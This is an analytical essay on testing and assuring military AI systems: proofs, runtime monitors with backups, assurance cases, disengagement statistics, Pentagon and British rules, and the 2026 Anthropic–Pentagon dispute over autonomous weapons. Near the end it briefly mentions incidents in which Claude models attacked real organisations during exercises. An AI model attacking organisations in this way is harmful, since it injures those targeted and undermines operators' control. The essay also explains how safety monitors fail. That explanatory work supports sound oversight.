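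A proof does not rely on counting test runs. Engineers might prove that a drone will never cross a boundary if it starts its turn 200 metres away, flies no faster than 50 metres a second and completes the turn within four seconds. The proof covers infinitely many flights, but it no longer applies if a gale makes the turn take six seconds.

Proofs of this kind work best on small, conventional programs. The National Academies committee says verifying neural networks needs further research before it works at scale. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative".

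### Safeguards that run with the system

Because the learned part of a system will sometimes go wrong, runtime assurance uses a monitor that hands over to a simpler backup. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, wants safety-critical systems to have safeguards of this kind. The response can be as mild as a car slowing down and taking more pictures when its recogniser's confidence is low.

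The attraction is partly arithmetical. Imagine a learned controller that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours. A monitor misses one mistake in 1,000, and the backup fails once in every 1,000 times that the monitor calls on it:

dangerous failures per hour ≈ 0.001 × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.000002

To show a rate of one failure in 500,000 hours directly, testers would need 1.5 million hours without a failure, but they can estimate the failure rate of each of the three parts with thousands of trials.

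This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the controller's mistakes. If fog causes half of the mistakes and also makes the monitor miss them, the system fails about once in 2,000 hours, 250 times as often as calculated. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of self-driving cars in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. Errors in one module made errors in others more likely, and statistical models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results less well.

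A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. This is harder for an aircraft than for a train, because an aircraft has to keep flying after a failure and can't just stop. A monitor that is too sensitive will keep sending a drone home unnecessarily, until its crew switches the monitor off.

### How much to trust the learned part

Engineers disagree about how much of a system's safety should rest on its learned part. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be as little as possible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

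1. Testing alone can't show that a system fails less than once in a billion demands.
2. Engineers of conventional systems get that far only because they also understand almost completely how the system works.
3. Nobody understands a learned model that well, because its inner workings come out of training on examples.
4. So the assurance has to come from simpler parts, which engineers do understand and which guard the model.

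They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to justify confidence in the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. (Here "trustworthiness" names a strategy, not the property that Tate defines.) Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes models more reliable, but point out that improving a model does not establish a justified limit on how often it fails. A model that fails half as often as its predecessor may still fail far too often, and its developers may not know its failure rate.

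A guard on an AI system may need the same ability as the system it guards. A conventional program can keep a drone inside a boundary, because this requires only a position and a map. It can't stop the drone from attacking a school bus unless something recognises the bus, and at present that requires another learned model. The same problem arises with language models. A simple program could reject a battle plan that sends an aircraft further than its fuel allows, but it couldn't check whether the plan was wise.

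Bloomfield and Rushby concede the point about perception and place the two approaches on a spectrum. For guards that rely on perception, they suggest combining different kinds of sensor or model, adding layers of defence and dividing the operational domain into small pieces. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, notes that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to make it safe, while machine-learning researchers want models that work everywhere.

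The model's quality matters even with a good guard. If the guard cuts dangerous failures a thousandfold, a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours needs a model that fails less than once in a million. Showing this takes three million hours of operation without a failure. The National Academies committee therefore asks for both learned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain and systems that can cope when those components fail.

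The minimal-trust view seems right where a guard can work from simple quantities such as position, speed or fuel. Where the harm depends on what an object is or what a sentence means, someone has to show that the learned part is reliable. The evidence currently supports only modest claims of reliability, which is a good reason to limit such systems to jobs where a failure rate of one in a few thousand is tolerable.

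Guards also do little about accidents in which every part meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby count the 737 Max crashes among these system failures, which come from interactions nobody foresaw. Engineers can miss these interactions if they define the system too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around it.

### Putting the argument in writing

Engineers collect all this in an assurance case, a document that states a claim about a system and sets out the evidence and reasoning behind it. Pan and colleagues give a set of headings for one. For a hypothetical launcher recogniser, the entries might read:

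| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Suggests launchers that an analyst may have missed |
| Operational domain | Daylight images from one sensor, with visibility above two kilometres |
| Failure | Missing a visible launcher, or flagging another vehicle |
| Measures | Recall and false-alarm rate, separately for each terrain |
| Test evidence | 3,000 images from places absent from the training data |
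| Monitoring | Analysts check a random 2 percent of unflagged images every week |
| Limits | No evidence about decoys |
| Evidence expires when | Developers retrain the model or the sensor changes |

An assurance case shows the gaps in the evidence. A commander who reads the entry on limits knows not to rely on this recogniser against an enemy with inflatable launchers, but could not have learned that from a list of test scores.

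An assurance case can also be persuasive but wrong. Boeing's assessment of its flight-control software depended on a false assumption about how pilots would react. Writing assumptions down lets a reviewer challenge them, and that reviewer should be someone who gains nothing from the system entering service.

### Learning from systems in use

Operators can collect far more experience with a system in the field than on any test range. A thousand drones that each fly 100 hours a year will log 100,000 hours in that year. If none of them fails, that supports a failure rate below three per 100,000 hours. But this evidence arrives only after the people underneath have been exposed to the risk. Pan and colleagues therefore advise starting with tasks that a person confirms, and holding back irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in the field.

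Operators have to record how much the system was used as well as how often it failed. Pan and colleagues show why with records of self-driving cars on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Companies had to report every disengagement, which here means that a car left autonomous mode. The researchers estimated how each company's rate per mile changed from month to month:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range for the change |
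|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

By raw counts Waymo looks worst, but it drove about 2.7 million miles and had the lowest rate of the four.

Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to be falling. The standard Poisson model assumes that events occur independently, so a month with nine expected disengagements will typically vary by about three either way. Waymo's counts had twice the variance that the model predicts, perhaps because the cars took different routes in different months or because problems came in clusters. Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to allow for this. The estimated fall was 1.9 times its standard error before the correction and 1.3 times afterwards. The usual threshold for distinguishing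 a change from zero is about 2, so the evidence of improvement fell just short before the correction and was weaker after it.

Waymo's cars may still have improved. The estimate is a 40 percent fall in the rate over two years, but the range runs from a 72 percent fall to a 28 percent rise. The researchers recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring and not report progress.

The records are also old, and they don't count crashes. A car can do something dangerous without leaving autonomous mode, and a cautious test driver may take over unnecessarily. A falling rate of common, minor events is also weak evidence about rare, severe ones. Cruise had one of the clearest improvements in the table, yet in 2023 California suspended its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down.

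AI agents don't yet have records even this good. Pan and colleagues say that collections of incident reports help engineers classify causes but can't give failure rates, because nobody has recorded how many hours the agents worked or how many actions they took.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

No American or British rule sets a number of clean trials that an AI system must complete. Under the Department of Defense manual, each programme sets its own required performance. Test agencies in the armed services plan and run the operational tests, and the programme manager must give them the training data and the model's technical details. For programmes on a special oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews and approves the test plans. The official in charge of the acquisition then decides whether to go ahead.

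The manual requires realistic data, continued testing in service, and attacks on the system by methods such as poisoning its data. Testers must also support ways to disengage a fielded system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode, if it starts to misbehave.

However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Those exclusions cover chatbots, most agents and many of the programs that fly drones. The military is moving ahead before test procedures mature. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These systems must still satisfy general testing rules, but not the procedures written for AI.

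Autonomous weapons need further approval under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. A law listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

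The directive requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a weapon that changes through machine learning must be tested again. That is the right rule for updates, but reviewers still have to decide how robust is "sufficiently robust". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the process, so outsiders can't tell what reviewers have accepted as sufficient.

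Much of this was changing by late 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days and required agencies to update their other guidance to match.

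Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a rapid revision might compress testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force. The memorandum itself calls for "rigorous" testing, so official policy is to be both fast and rigorous. The revised directive will show which takes priority.

The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is more demanding than the National Academies' definition, which refers to a known range of disturbances. It is also much harder to test, because conditions outside the intended ones have no obvious limit. The memorandum also forbids suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated purpose of this rule is to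 protect troops who depend on the system, but it should also protect test evidence, since one unannounced update could invalidate months of trials.

The Pentagon can't abolish the operational test office alone, because Congress created it by statute, but it can shrink the office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46, about half the previous number. Meanwhile, the offices that buy and use autonomous systems are growing. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding most of these systems, apart from current major programmes. That manager reports to the deputy secretary, who can also waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. On 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on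 the first deadlines for the new command, which was still being set up.

Congress has pushed gently in the other direction. Its 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The House and Senate drafts for 2027 both cover autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version is less extensive and final passage is uncertain.

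Britain relies more on named officials and less on a separate test office. Under JSP 936, each defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people. The directive requires confidence in a system to be proportionate to the reliance placed on it. This fits the statistics of testing, since 300 trials without a failure might be enough for an analyst's aid but far too few for a weapon. The rule also gives a project team under pressure a lot of discretion over what counts as proportionate.

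### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who may judge whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement in February that the leading models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would put troops and civilians at risk. He didn't oppose the weapons permanently, and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

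A few hours before that statement, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had written that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company dictating how it makes operational decisions. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* recounts that in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the company's business with the government and military contractors. By June the two were in a legal battle. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the June memorandum, which tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Many people took that clause as a response to the dispute.

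A defence official later described the government's general position in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official also said that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, which overstates what the directive requires. The 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but allows weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

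Anthropic has the stronger argument on reliability. Nobody has published failure rates for language models in this role, and the Pentagon's test manual doesn't cover them. The later incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during exercises also make Amodei's warning look reasonable. But Anthropic was judging its models in general. A model with a narrow job, such as ranking possible targets inside a guarded system, might meet a standard that the same model would fail if it controlled the whole weapon.

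The Pentagon's best point is that a commander can't plan around a tool that its maker may withdraw, and that elected governments, not suppliers, answer for how a country fights. But making the chain of command responsible doesn't lower a model's failure rate. An officer who will answer for a weapon has good reason to ask how many trials it has passed, under what conditions, and whether anyone has updated it since.
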